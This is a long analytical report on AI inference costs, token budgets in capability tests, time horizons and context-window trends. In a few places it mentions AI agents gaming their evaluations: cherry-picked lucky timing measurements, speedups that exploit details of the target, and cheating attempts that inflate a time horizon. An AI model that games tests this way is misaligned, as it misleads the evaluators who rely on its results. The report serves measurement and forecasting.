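Comparing two models shows what a customer gains from one release. To measure a trend, researchers need to track the price of reaching the same score across many models and dates. The March 2026 version of *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, tracks this price on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics problems), and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs).

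The researchers collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, using the cheapest provider at each date. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs to get the price of one complete run. If a provider changed its price, they added a new data point. GPQA Diamond has the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models, and SWE-bench Verified has the least, with 21 prices for 19 models.

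They then fitted this equation to each benchmark separately:

log(price of a run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The logit of a score Y is ln(Y / (1 − Y)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The β₁ term accounts for better models costing more, and β₂ measures how the price changes over time at a constant score. With time in years and natural logarithms, a β₂ of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

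The main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and price. These are the annual reduction factors, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, hardware removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
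| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | – | – |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the first column as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. The second column is meant to remove the effect of competition, since sellers of open-weight models have little profit to give up. The third column also removes the effect of cheaper hardware. The researchers use an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing performance falls 30% a year, so they divide by 1 / 0.7, or 1.43. That leaves a factor of about 3 per year for better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and distillation.

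The factor of 3 depends heavily on which models the researchers included. When they used every open-weight model, the GPQA figure after removing the effect of hardware was 0.85, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.7, which is consistent with no progress. They argue that many of those models were designed for speed or other abilities, so their prices on one benchmark are weak evidence about technical progress. That's plausible, but the factor of 3 then describes the best offers on the market rather than a typical new model.

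The average also covers a wide range of rates. The price fell by a factor of about 31 a year among models with the highest GPQA scores, but by a factor of only 1.7 among those with the lowest.

The evidence for agents is much weaker. The interval for SWE-bench Verified includes a price increase, and the researchers had no historical prices for cached tokens, so they used current ones. Their trend would therefore not show a change like the 75% cut for Fable 5.1.

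### Why the best models still cost more to run

In the same data, the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, depending on the benchmark. This is compatible with the falling prices because those are for a fixed score, while the highest score keeps rising. Suppose the best model one year scores 60% on a benchmark and costs $10 to run. A year later, another model reaches 60% for $1.50, while the new leader reasons at much greater length, scores 80% and costs $50. The price of a 60% score has fallen almost sevenfold, while the price of the best score has risen fivefold.

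Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. By 17 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored within one point of it at $1.04 per task, 62% less than Fable 5's $2.75. In September, Fable 5.1 took the top score, at a cost 20% higher than Fable 5's on the same tests.

The range of 3 to 18 is less certain than the trend at a fixed score, because few models set a record. The frontier sample contains seven models for GPQA and five for each of the other benchmarks.

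They also measured how quickly scores rose at a constant price per run, which is METR's other comparison. On GPQA, the logit of the score rose by 1.30 a year among the models in the main analysis, and by 0.68 after controlling for price. A score of 50% would rise to 79% in a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second, so about half of the progress was associated with higher spending. For software and mathematics, controlling for price lowered the rates by only about 15% to 20%.

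List prices show neither trend well. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) sorted 62 published prices from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers. The price of economy models halved every 1.1 years, but time explained only 3% of the variation in flagship prices. The flagship result is partly due to how Du defined the tier, as models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens. A model whose price drops below $5 leaves the tier instead of lowering its average. Du's figures are useful for budgeting within a tier, but they don't hold quality constant.

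### Why Epoch AI found falls of 9 to 900 times

The range of 9 to 900 times a year comes from a 2025 Epoch AI study, which estimated that the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 40 a year. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are lower.

Most importantly, Epoch AI tracked the price per token, not the price of a run. If the token price falls by a factor of 40 but the newer model writes five times as many tokens, the run becomes only eight times cheaper. Epoch AI's data also begin earlier, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and include far fewer models for each trend.

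Epoch AI's published data show how much a short series can affect an annual rate. The 900-fold rate matches Epoch AI's trend for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, which includes four models and covers seven months. Over that time the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens, about 62-fold. The annual rate assumes the same pace would have continued for another five months. For GPT-4's score on the same test, the fitted line gives the reported 40-fold fall per year, but the first and last prices alone give about 27-fold.

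Epoch AI warned that the fastest price drops were recent and might not last. A drop of 5 to 10 times a year is the better starting point for forecasting what customers will pay for question answering. No comparable trend exists yet for long agent sessions, so it's safer to measure the cost of the same tasks again with each new model.

### Promotional prices, changing tests and narrow models

A temporary discount can look like technical progress. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 at a third off its standard price, which lowered its cost per task from $2.29 to $1.53, from above that of Opus 4.8 to below it. Anthropic had said the discount would end on 1 September, but its page for Fable 5.1, released that day, still lists Sonnet 5 at the lower price.

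An analyst should therefore record the number of tokens of each type and calculate the cost at both the discounted and the standard price. The discounted price is right for next month's budget, and the standard price is right for a trend. Gundlach and colleagues left out models with a price of zero because they took those prices to be promotions. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer's normal price covers its costs. If several unrelated providers charge about the same for an open-weight model, that is some evidence that the price covers costs.

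The choice of tests can change the verdict on a model within days. When Astra came out on 3 September, it was level with Sol on the Intelligence Index, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* quotes the conclusion that higher prices outweighed its token savings. Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the index the next day. It had good reason to drop GPQA Diamond, which the best models had nearly solved, and it added harder tests of office work and long documents. Astra itself had not changed, but it was now 4 points ahead of Sol. By 9 September the lead was 6 points, and Astra had drawn level with Fable 5.1.

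Costs from different versions of an index aren't comparable. Fable 5.1's cost per task was $3.76 on 1 September and $7.63 eight days later. Astra's rose from $3.26 to $6.24 in a later version, according to Artificial Analysis. Token prices didn't change. Putting these figures on one chart would make it look as if both models had become about twice as expensive.

Models with the same score can also differ in ability. Opus 5 scored about the same as Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index but knew fewer facts. Sonnet 5 matched or beat Opus 4.8 on office work but did worse on difficult physics. The problem is worse for small models, especially those distilled from a larger model or trained on material similar to the test.

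Phi 4, a small model, is the last point in several of Epoch AI's price trends. It matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and beat it on mathematics, and it cost $0.12 per million tokens, compared with $7.50 for GPT-4o. But it scored lower than even the original GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When Phi 4 came out in December 2024, the cheapest model in the data that matched GPT-4 on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU cost $2.19 per million tokens, 18 times as much as Phi 4. Two months later, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched GPT-4 on both tests for $0.18.

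An estimate of what an ability costs should use the cheapest model that reaches the required score on every relevant test, including at least one test newer than the model. Customers can apply the same rule to their own work by choosing 50 recent tasks before looking at any results, then running each model on them at several effort levels.

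## Setting the token budget of a capability test

An agent that fails a test may be unable to do the task, or it may have run out of tokens before it finished. Testers usually set a token budget, the total number of tokens a model may use on one task, to limit the cost of long runs. According to *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the best models with a budget of 2.5 million tokens succeed 80% of the time on cybersecurity exercises that take an expert about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they succeed at the same rate on exercises that take an expert about 14 hours.

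### A score for every budget

Suppose an agent attempts a task five times with a budget of 50 million tokens. Four attempts succeed, after 0.8 million, 3 million, 9 million and 40 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The agent's success rate is 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 60% with 10 million and 80% with 50 million. In general, for a budget of t tokens:

S(t) = attempts that succeed within t tokens / all attempts

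One set of long runs gives the score at every smaller token budget, so a tester doesn't have to repeat the test at each one. This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way with a smaller budget, which may be wrong if it can track how many tokens it has left.

The budget can be much larger than the context window because it counts the tokens in every request, including history the model rereads. The agent from earlier sections starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step. In a 200,000-token window without compaction, it has to stop after 96 requests, having used about 10 million tokens, so a larger budget would make no difference. If the scaffold instead summarises the history back to 10,000 tokens each time it reaches 130,000, one cycle takes 61 requests and about 4.3 million tokens. A budget of 50 million then covers nearly 12 cycles, or about 700 steps.

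### How much a larger budget adds

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) plots these curves for seven benchmarks. The researchers, most of them at AISI, ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models from May 2025 to March 2026 on five of the benchmarks and reused AISI's earlier results for the other two, which test cybersecurity.

Each model made ten attempts at every task in the five main benchmarks. In half of the attempts, it received feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct, and in the other half it received only an acknowledgement. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the scaffold compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens.

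The table compares the highest budget that other testers commonly use with the budget in this study. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1 |
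| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench came from a budget increase of only 37%. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro had nearly levelled off, and those on HealthBench had done so within its usual small budget. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the researchers used only 12 problems, and the gain has a margin of error of 11 points either way.

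AISI also reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, but doesn't specify whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. This is consistent with the small gains in the table, which start from much higher budgets. Some testers stop at about 0.9 million tokens on TerminalBench and 0.5 million on SWE-Bench Pro, so they would miss most of the 25%. Readers often can't tell which budget a tester used, since 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked on the seven benchmarks gave no token limit.

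To decide whether a curve has flattened, the researchers looked at the last doubling of the budget:

slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

The curve counted as flat if its slope was below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 62% with 10 million has a slope of 2 / log₁₀(2), or about 6.6, so it is still improving. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models with results on AISI's short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million.

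The rules for submitting answers also affected the scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, answers after the first added 25 points when the model was told whether it was right, but only 9 when it wasn't told. The condition with feedback resembles programming, where an agent can run tests, more than medical advice. The curves are also based on a model's best answer, while a user with no way to check would have to rely on the last one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the condition without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

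A tester can also divide the budget among several attempts. When ten attempts shared the full budget, at least one was correct on 61% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 42% for one long attempt. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget raised the score only from 67% to 70%, because each attempt needs many tokens to make progress. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with a split budget.

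### The cost of the last few successes

A tester might pay for very long runs because models can solve some tasks only with a large token budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of the short cyber tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Most of the cost of such a test comes from running many tasks several times each.

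Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 5 points, the first 5 points above a 10-million-token budget take 10 million more tokens, the next 5 take another 20 million, and the 5 after that take another 40 million.

Irregular suggests comparing the cost per success at different budgets. This cost is high on very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. Suppose the average attempt costs $1 with a small budget, $4 with a medium one and $14 with a large one, and the success rates are 4%, 25% and 40%. A success then costs $25, $16 or $35. The medium budget is the best value for a customer, but a tester who wants to know the most a model can do would underestimate its success rate by 15 percentage points if they chose the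 budget by cost per success.

### Two kinds of improvement between generations

A new model may score higher than its predecessor on the same token budget, and it may also gain more from a larger budget. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* measured both effects on simulated computer networks, using seven models from August 2024 to February 2026. The main test, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. With the same budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8, so extra tokens can't explain the improvement.

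Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%, and the gains didn't level off. A 59% gain would raise an average of 9.8 steps to about 15.6. No model completed the whole test with less than 30 million tokens, so a tester with a limit of 10 million would have concluded that none of them could.

A tester needs both models' scores at both token budgets to separate the two kinds of improvement. Suppose the old model goes from 20% to 26% when the budget rises tenfold, and the new one goes from 35% to 60%. The new model leads by 15 points on the small budget and by 34 on the large one, so a test on the small budget alone would miss more than half of the improvement.

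McFadyen and colleagues also compared generations task by task. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and solved them more consistently on five. Token efficiency improved less evenly. The fitted trends imply that, on tasks of average difficulty that it could solve, the newest model needed about three-quarters fewer output tokens than the oldest on the short cyber tasks, a third fewer on TerminalBench and a fifth fewer on SWE-Bench Pro. Efficiency showed no clear change on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. Better token efficiency therefore explains part of the higher scores on a fixed budget, but the researchers attribute most of the progress to newer models solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently. Despite the average gains, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

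AISI's latest network test, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't interrupted. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the earlier generation, never succeeded. The test had no human defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more access than intended.

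GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). With a cap of 50 million tokens, at least half of its successful runs would have counted as failures.

GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429, so GPT-6.2 Astra cost 61% less. Lower prices could explain much of the saving, because OpenAI charges 20% less for new input and output on GPT-6.2 Astra and 60% less for cached input. At list prices, those cuts alone would bring $429 down to between $172 and $343, depending on the share of cached input. Token counts for both models would show how much of the saving came from the newer model working more efficiently.

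### Time horizons depend on the budget too

METR's time horizon summarises results on many tasks as one length of task. METR first measures or estimates how long each task takes a human expert. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has this form:

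chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task, 50% on a 2-hour task and 20% on an 8-hour task. These are averages over tasks that can differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks close to that length, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time and had mixed results on the rest.

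METR gives each run a token limit and a time limit. Afterwards, it checks whether the token limit was high enough, because it wants to measure what the model can do without being held back by that limit. It chooses the scaffold on a separate set of practice tasks.

AISI instead caps every model at 2.5 million tokens per task for its cyber trend. It acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this understates what models can do. But the fixed cap makes models from different years comparable, and without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

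With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the 80% time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Among models from the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. At that rate, a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months on the smaller budget would double about every 2.9 months on the larger one. A forecaster who combines horizons from different budgets could mistake a change in the token budget for a change in the pace of progress.

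A fixed token budget distorts the time horizon because it cuts off the longest tasks first. Across 289 software and cyber tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task grew roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. If a 1-hour task needs 3 million tokens, an 8-hour task would need between 13 million and 24 million. With a cap of 10 million, an agent could finish the 1-hour task but not the 8-hour one, however capable it was.

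The longest horizons are also uncertain for other reasons. AISI's 14-hour figure exceeds the longest task in its test, which takes 12 hours, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Scoring rules can matter even more than budgets. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

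### Whether longer horizons cost more per hour of work

If longer tasks need more tokens, some of the growth in time horizons may come from higher spending. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this could make the trend misleading. If the cost of running an agent on a task grows faster than the task's length, the newest agents become less competitive with human workers even as their horizons grow. The trend would then show what agents can do at great expense, well before using them makes economic sense.

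Ord calculates a model's hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task at the model's time horizon by the hours the task takes a human. He estimated from a METR chart of performance against cost that o3 cost $350 per human hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. On shorter tasks, o3 cost as little as $40 per hour. Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, but the sample was small and the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models may have been too high.

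Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that a larger bill can simply reflect a larger task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares the cost of the agent with what a person would charge for the same work. In this invented example, a person charges $120 an hour:

| | Human cost | Agent cost | Agent's share of human cost |
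|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old model, 1-hour task | $120 | $6 | 5% |
| New model, 8-hour task, as Redwood expects | $960 | $48 | 5% |
| New model, 8-hour task, as Ord fears | $960 | $480 | 50% |

In the second row, spending rises eightfold but the agent's cost stays the same share of the person's, so this kind of progress can continue. In the third row, that share rises tenfold, and another tenfold rise would make the agent five times as expensive as the person. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the kind in the second row, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its graphs use made-up data to illustrate the distinction, so they aren't evidence for that view.

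AISI's token data give Redwood's view some support. If the minimum number of tokens scales with task length to the power of 1.0, the number per human hour is the same for long and short tasks. With a power of 0.7, it falls by almost half between a 1-hour and an 8-hour task. But these figures come from the successful runs that used the fewest tokens across all models, and the newest models may typically use far more tokens or cost more per token.

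The agent's starting cost as a share of the human cost also matters. An expert paid $150 an hour would charge $1,800 for the longest of AISI's short cyber tasks, while no run in the study with Irregular cost more than $60, about 3% of that. Failed attempts raise the cost of a success, but agents could still become much more expensive on such tasks before hiring people would be cheaper.

Ord's concern fits the price data from Gundlach and colleagues, in which the cost of running the best model on the same benchmark rose roughly 3- to 18-fold a year. The questions didn't get longer, so the model's cost rose as a share of what a person would charge. On AISI's network test, however, performance rose from 1.7 to 9.8 steps without any increase in tokens. Recent progress has therefore come partly from higher spending and partly from better models. Measuring the balance for long tasks would require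 tracking the agent's cost as a share of human cost at each new model's time horizon.

### Comparing agents and people on the same budget

In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure that puts the costs of an agent and a person on one graph. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget in dollars at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent gives better value below that budget, and the person does above it. The measure suits problems with a continuous score, such as making a program faster, where a time horizon would record only success or failure. The measure can also include the cost of the agent's experiments.

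METR estimated the cost of human progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the shortest possible time. From interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each entry, METR concluded that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

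Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for tokens and computing time. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed their solutions again, because both had picked out lucky measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%.

Opus 4.8 had the longest expenditure horizon, at $3,300. At $2,500 per 1%, a person would gain about 1.3% for that money. For $10,000, a person would gain about 4%, far more than any of the agents. The contest's maintainer judged only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup worth keeping, because some of the changes exploited details of the target and wouldn't work elsewhere.

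The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. The top estimate is also larger than the budget for a run, so it depends on the agent's curve staying flat beyond that budget. Anyone who reports an expenditure horizon should therefore also give the assumed human cost.

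The measure also stops working once agents are better value at every budget, because the two curves no longer cross. This has already happened on four research tasks in *TasteVal* (2026), where Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed human experts at lower cost throughout the tested range. For such cases, METR suggests reporting how much the agent spends per 1% of improvement.

### A procedure for choosing and reporting a budget

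1. **Choose the largest budget.** Start from the human time for the longest task and the tokens that similar tasks have needed. If the test is meant to show what a well-funded user could achieve, the budget should reflect what such a user would pay. Include the budget of any older result that the new one will be compared with.
2. **Fix the scaffold.** Switch compaction on, and remove limits on turns or time that would end a run before its tokens run out. METR's scaffold also encouraged agents to continue, because they often declared themselves finished too early. Use the same rules for every model, including how many answers it may submit and whether it learns if they are right.
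3. **Run every task several times at the largest budget.** Five runs per task is a reasonable start. To save money, AISI offers a free tool called optstop, which continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.
4. **Plot the curve.** Record how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded, and read off the scores at budgets such as 1 million, 3 million, 10 million, 30 million and 100 million tokens.
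5. **Add the cost in dollars.** Equal token budgets can have very different prices. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token network test by AISI cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.
6. **Check for a plateau.** Compare the scores at the full budget and at half of it. Then count how many failed runs used up their tokens and how many gave up or repeated themselves. If many were still working when the tokens ran out, the curve may rise again even if it looks flat.
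7. **Report the result with its conditions.** Give the score, budget, cost per run, scaffold and number of runs. If there is no plateau, call the score a lower bound.

Suppose a tester runs each of 100 tasks five times, with a budget of 100 million tokens per run. The model succeeds in 290 of the 500 runs by 50 million tokens and in 315 by the end, so its score rises from 58% to 63%. The slope is 5 / 0.301, or about 17 points per tenfold increase in tokens, which is far from flat. The tester could write, "The model scored at least 63% with 100 million tokens per run, and its score was still rising. The average run cost $40 in a basic scaffold with compaction."

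It is harder to tell whether the curve is flat or still rising when only a few runs succeed late. With 500 runs, a slope of 1 point per tenfold increase in the token budget corresponds to 1.5 successes in the last doubling, so the curve would count as flat with one late success and rising with two. The tester should therefore report the number of late successes along with the slope.

Even a flat curve applies only to the scaffold tested, since better tools might raise it. If the curve is flat because the model solved everything, the test was too easy to find the model's limit. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI's advice to read the result as "a floor, not a ceiling".

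## Forecasting from the growth of context windows

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer context windows of about a million tokens. In 2025 the growth of context windows looked like one of the steepest trends in AI, and if it had continued, the longest windows would now hold about 10 billion tokens.

### Window sizes since 2019

The early figures in this table come mostly from AI Central's *The Context Window*, and those for July 2023 to April 2025 come mostly from Epoch AI.

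| Date | Model | Window (tokens) |
|---|---|---:|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 1,024 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 |
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 4,096 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 8,192 |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, extended | 2,000,000 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 |
| July 2026 | Refiant Protea | 10,000,000 |
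| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 |
| December 2026 | SubQ Savant | 4,000,000 |

Context windows grew fourfold between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, or about 45% a year, and then about 240-fold in the 14 months from GPT-4 to the extended Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google described that model's 2-million-token window as a step towards "infinite context".

Since then, the leading developers have mostly converged on a million tokens. Google's largest window shrank from 2 million tokens to 1 million. OpenAI cut its window from a million with GPT-4.1 to 400,000 with GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *GPT-5.4 reportedly brings a million-token context window and an extreme reasoning mode* describes the return to a million in March 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic had given an Opus model a million-token window for the first time.

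Smaller companies offer longer windows. According to TechCabal's *Refiant AI launches 10 million-token large language model* (2026), anyone can use Refiant's 10-million-token model, Protea, for free, and the company has an internal prototype that takes 100 million tokens. Mirendil (2026) announced Fern, a model with a 10-million-token window, but EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) listed access as "coming soon" in mid-November. SoylentNews reported that Subquadratic planned a 50-million-token model when it launched its 12-million-token one in May, but its December model has a 4-million-token window. The longest available windows are therefore about as long as Llama 4 Scout's was in April 2025.

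### Testing the 30-fold trend

Epoch AI collected the window sizes of 123 models released from May 2023 to mid-2025. It kept each model whose window was among the ten longest on the day of its release, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window size against date. The slope implies that the longest windows grew about 30-fold a year, doubling every two and a half months. Refitting the line to 1,000 random resamples of the data gave a 90% interval of 10- to 50-fold a year.

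A forecaster could have started from the 2 million tokens of May 2024 and extended the trend by two and a half years, to November 2026:

2,000,000 × 30^2.5 ≈ 9.9 billion tokens

| | Window in November 2026 |
|---|---:|
| Forecast at 50-fold a year | 35 billion |
| Forecast at 30-fold a year | 9.9 billion |
| Forecast at 10-fold a year | 630 million |
| Longest windows on offer | about 10 million |
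| Leading developers' flagship models | about 1 million |

Even the bottom of the interval is about 60 times the length of the longest windows. The interval covers uncertainty about the slope during the period studied but not the chance that growth will stop, because resampling old data can't produce a break in the trend that hasn't happened yet.

Epoch AI's data already contained signs of a slowdown. Apart from Llama 4 Scout, no model in the data exceeded the 2 million tokens reached in May 2024. A line fitted to only the 13 long-window models released from 23 May 2024 onwards rises about 3.4-fold a year, or about 1.3-fold without Llama 4 Scout. Thirteen models are too few to give a precise rate, but were enough to cast doubt on 30-fold growth. Anyone extending a trend can make the same check by fitting the later part of the data separately.

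In Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, published at the end of 2025, Kai Williams gave an 80% chance that frontier models' context windows would stay around one million tokens. With less than a month of 2026 left, they have stayed there, so he judged the slowdown correctly. He expected the growing compute needed for attention to hold back larger windows, and smaller windows to do most jobs just as well for less money.

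In March 2026, Latent Space's *Context Drought* offered to bet that context windows would not meaningfully exceed a million tokens for another two years. It was responding to a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that they would become 100 times longer. Several small companies had already passed a million tokens or soon would, so the outcome of the bet depends on which models count, and a usable forecast has to name the developers it covers.

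### Why the flagships stopped near a million

Cost is the most common explanation for the plateau. Epoch AI notes in an essay on long contexts that Google DeepMind had a 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro but didn't release it because it was too expensive to run. So the plateau doesn't reflect a technical inability to build longer windows. Latent Space blames a worldwide shortage of memory chips, which would leave providers without enough memory to store the KV caches of longer conversations.

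The memory needed per token has fallen enormously, which weakens this explanation. At DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 890 bytes per token, the cache for 10 million tokens would take up 8.9 GB, about a ninth of the memory on one H100, but DeepSeek trained the model only up to a million tokens. The shortage could still matter, because a provider that is short of chips may prefer to use the savings to serve more customers, but using less memory per token doesn't by itself lead to longer windows.

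Prices also suggest that at least one provider no longer finds million-token prompts hard to serve. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in February 2026 with double the input price for prompts above 200,000 tokens. Willison recorded that Anthropic dropped the surcharge five weeks later, while OpenAI and Google kept theirs. Far longer inputs would still be expensive. Filling the forecast 10-billion-token window once would cost $80,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million tokens.

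Weak demand is harder to establish. Google's return from 2 million tokens to 1 million suggests that few customers needed the longer window, and the larger developers didn't match Llama 4 Scout's 10 million. But Scout was usable over only a small fraction of that length, and customers who ignored it might have paid for a long window that worked well.

There is more direct evidence that substitutes such as compaction have reduced the need for larger windows. TechDevNotes, a log of changes to Google's developer documentation, describes an agent from September 2026 with a window of about 1,048,576 tokens. The agent compacts its history into a summary at around 135,000 tokens, when the window is only 13% full. Anthropic introduced compaction and teams of parallel agents together with its first million-token Opus, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*.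 If a developer's own agent rarely fills a million-token window, a ten-million-token window would do little for it.

Subquadratic, a company that sells long context windows, objects that summaries and searches can discard information before it is clear whether the model will need it, and that going over a long text repeatedly is slow and expensive. The objection serves the company's interests, but it is sound for work that depends on details nobody could have picked out in advance. It is less persuasive for ordinary software projects, where an agent can reopen a file.

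Context windows have probably plateaued both because long inputs are expensive enough that developers look for alternatives, and because those alternatives work well enough that cheaper memory hasn't led to longer windows. If so, the sign of renewed growth to watch for is agents filling much more of their windows before compacting their histories.

### What kept growing

Models became much better at using their context windows. Epoch AI applied its trend method to the input length at which a model's accuracy falls to 80%, and found that this length grew 3,000-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 200- to 20,000-fold. The interval is wide because the data covered less than a year and only a few models had reached 100,000 tokens.

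That rate shouldn't be extrapolated, because usable length can't exceed the context window. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached a usable length of 877,000 tokens in June 2025, and at 3,000-fold a year it would have filled its million-token window six days later. Once models approach the limit on an easy test, further progress shows up only on harder ones.

A harder test, 8-needle MRCR, gives a more useful estimate. Usable length at 80% accuracy rose from 8,000 tokens with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 to at least 512,000 with GPT-6 Astra 15 months later, a 64-fold increase, or about 28-fold a year. This rate is rough because different testers ran the two models and Gemini's true limit was somewhere between 8,000 tokens and the next length tested. Still, usable length on this test grew roughly as fast as context windows once had, while the flagships' windows hardly changed.

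Progress has been uneven. On MRCR v2, another version of this test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens, while the smaller and older Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%. AI Central's *The million token models* gives 78.3% for Opus 4.6 and 26.3% for Gemini, which has an equally long window. Yet the SoylentNews article gives only 32.2% for Opus 4.7. Unless that figure comes from different settings, long-context retrieval got much worse from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7.

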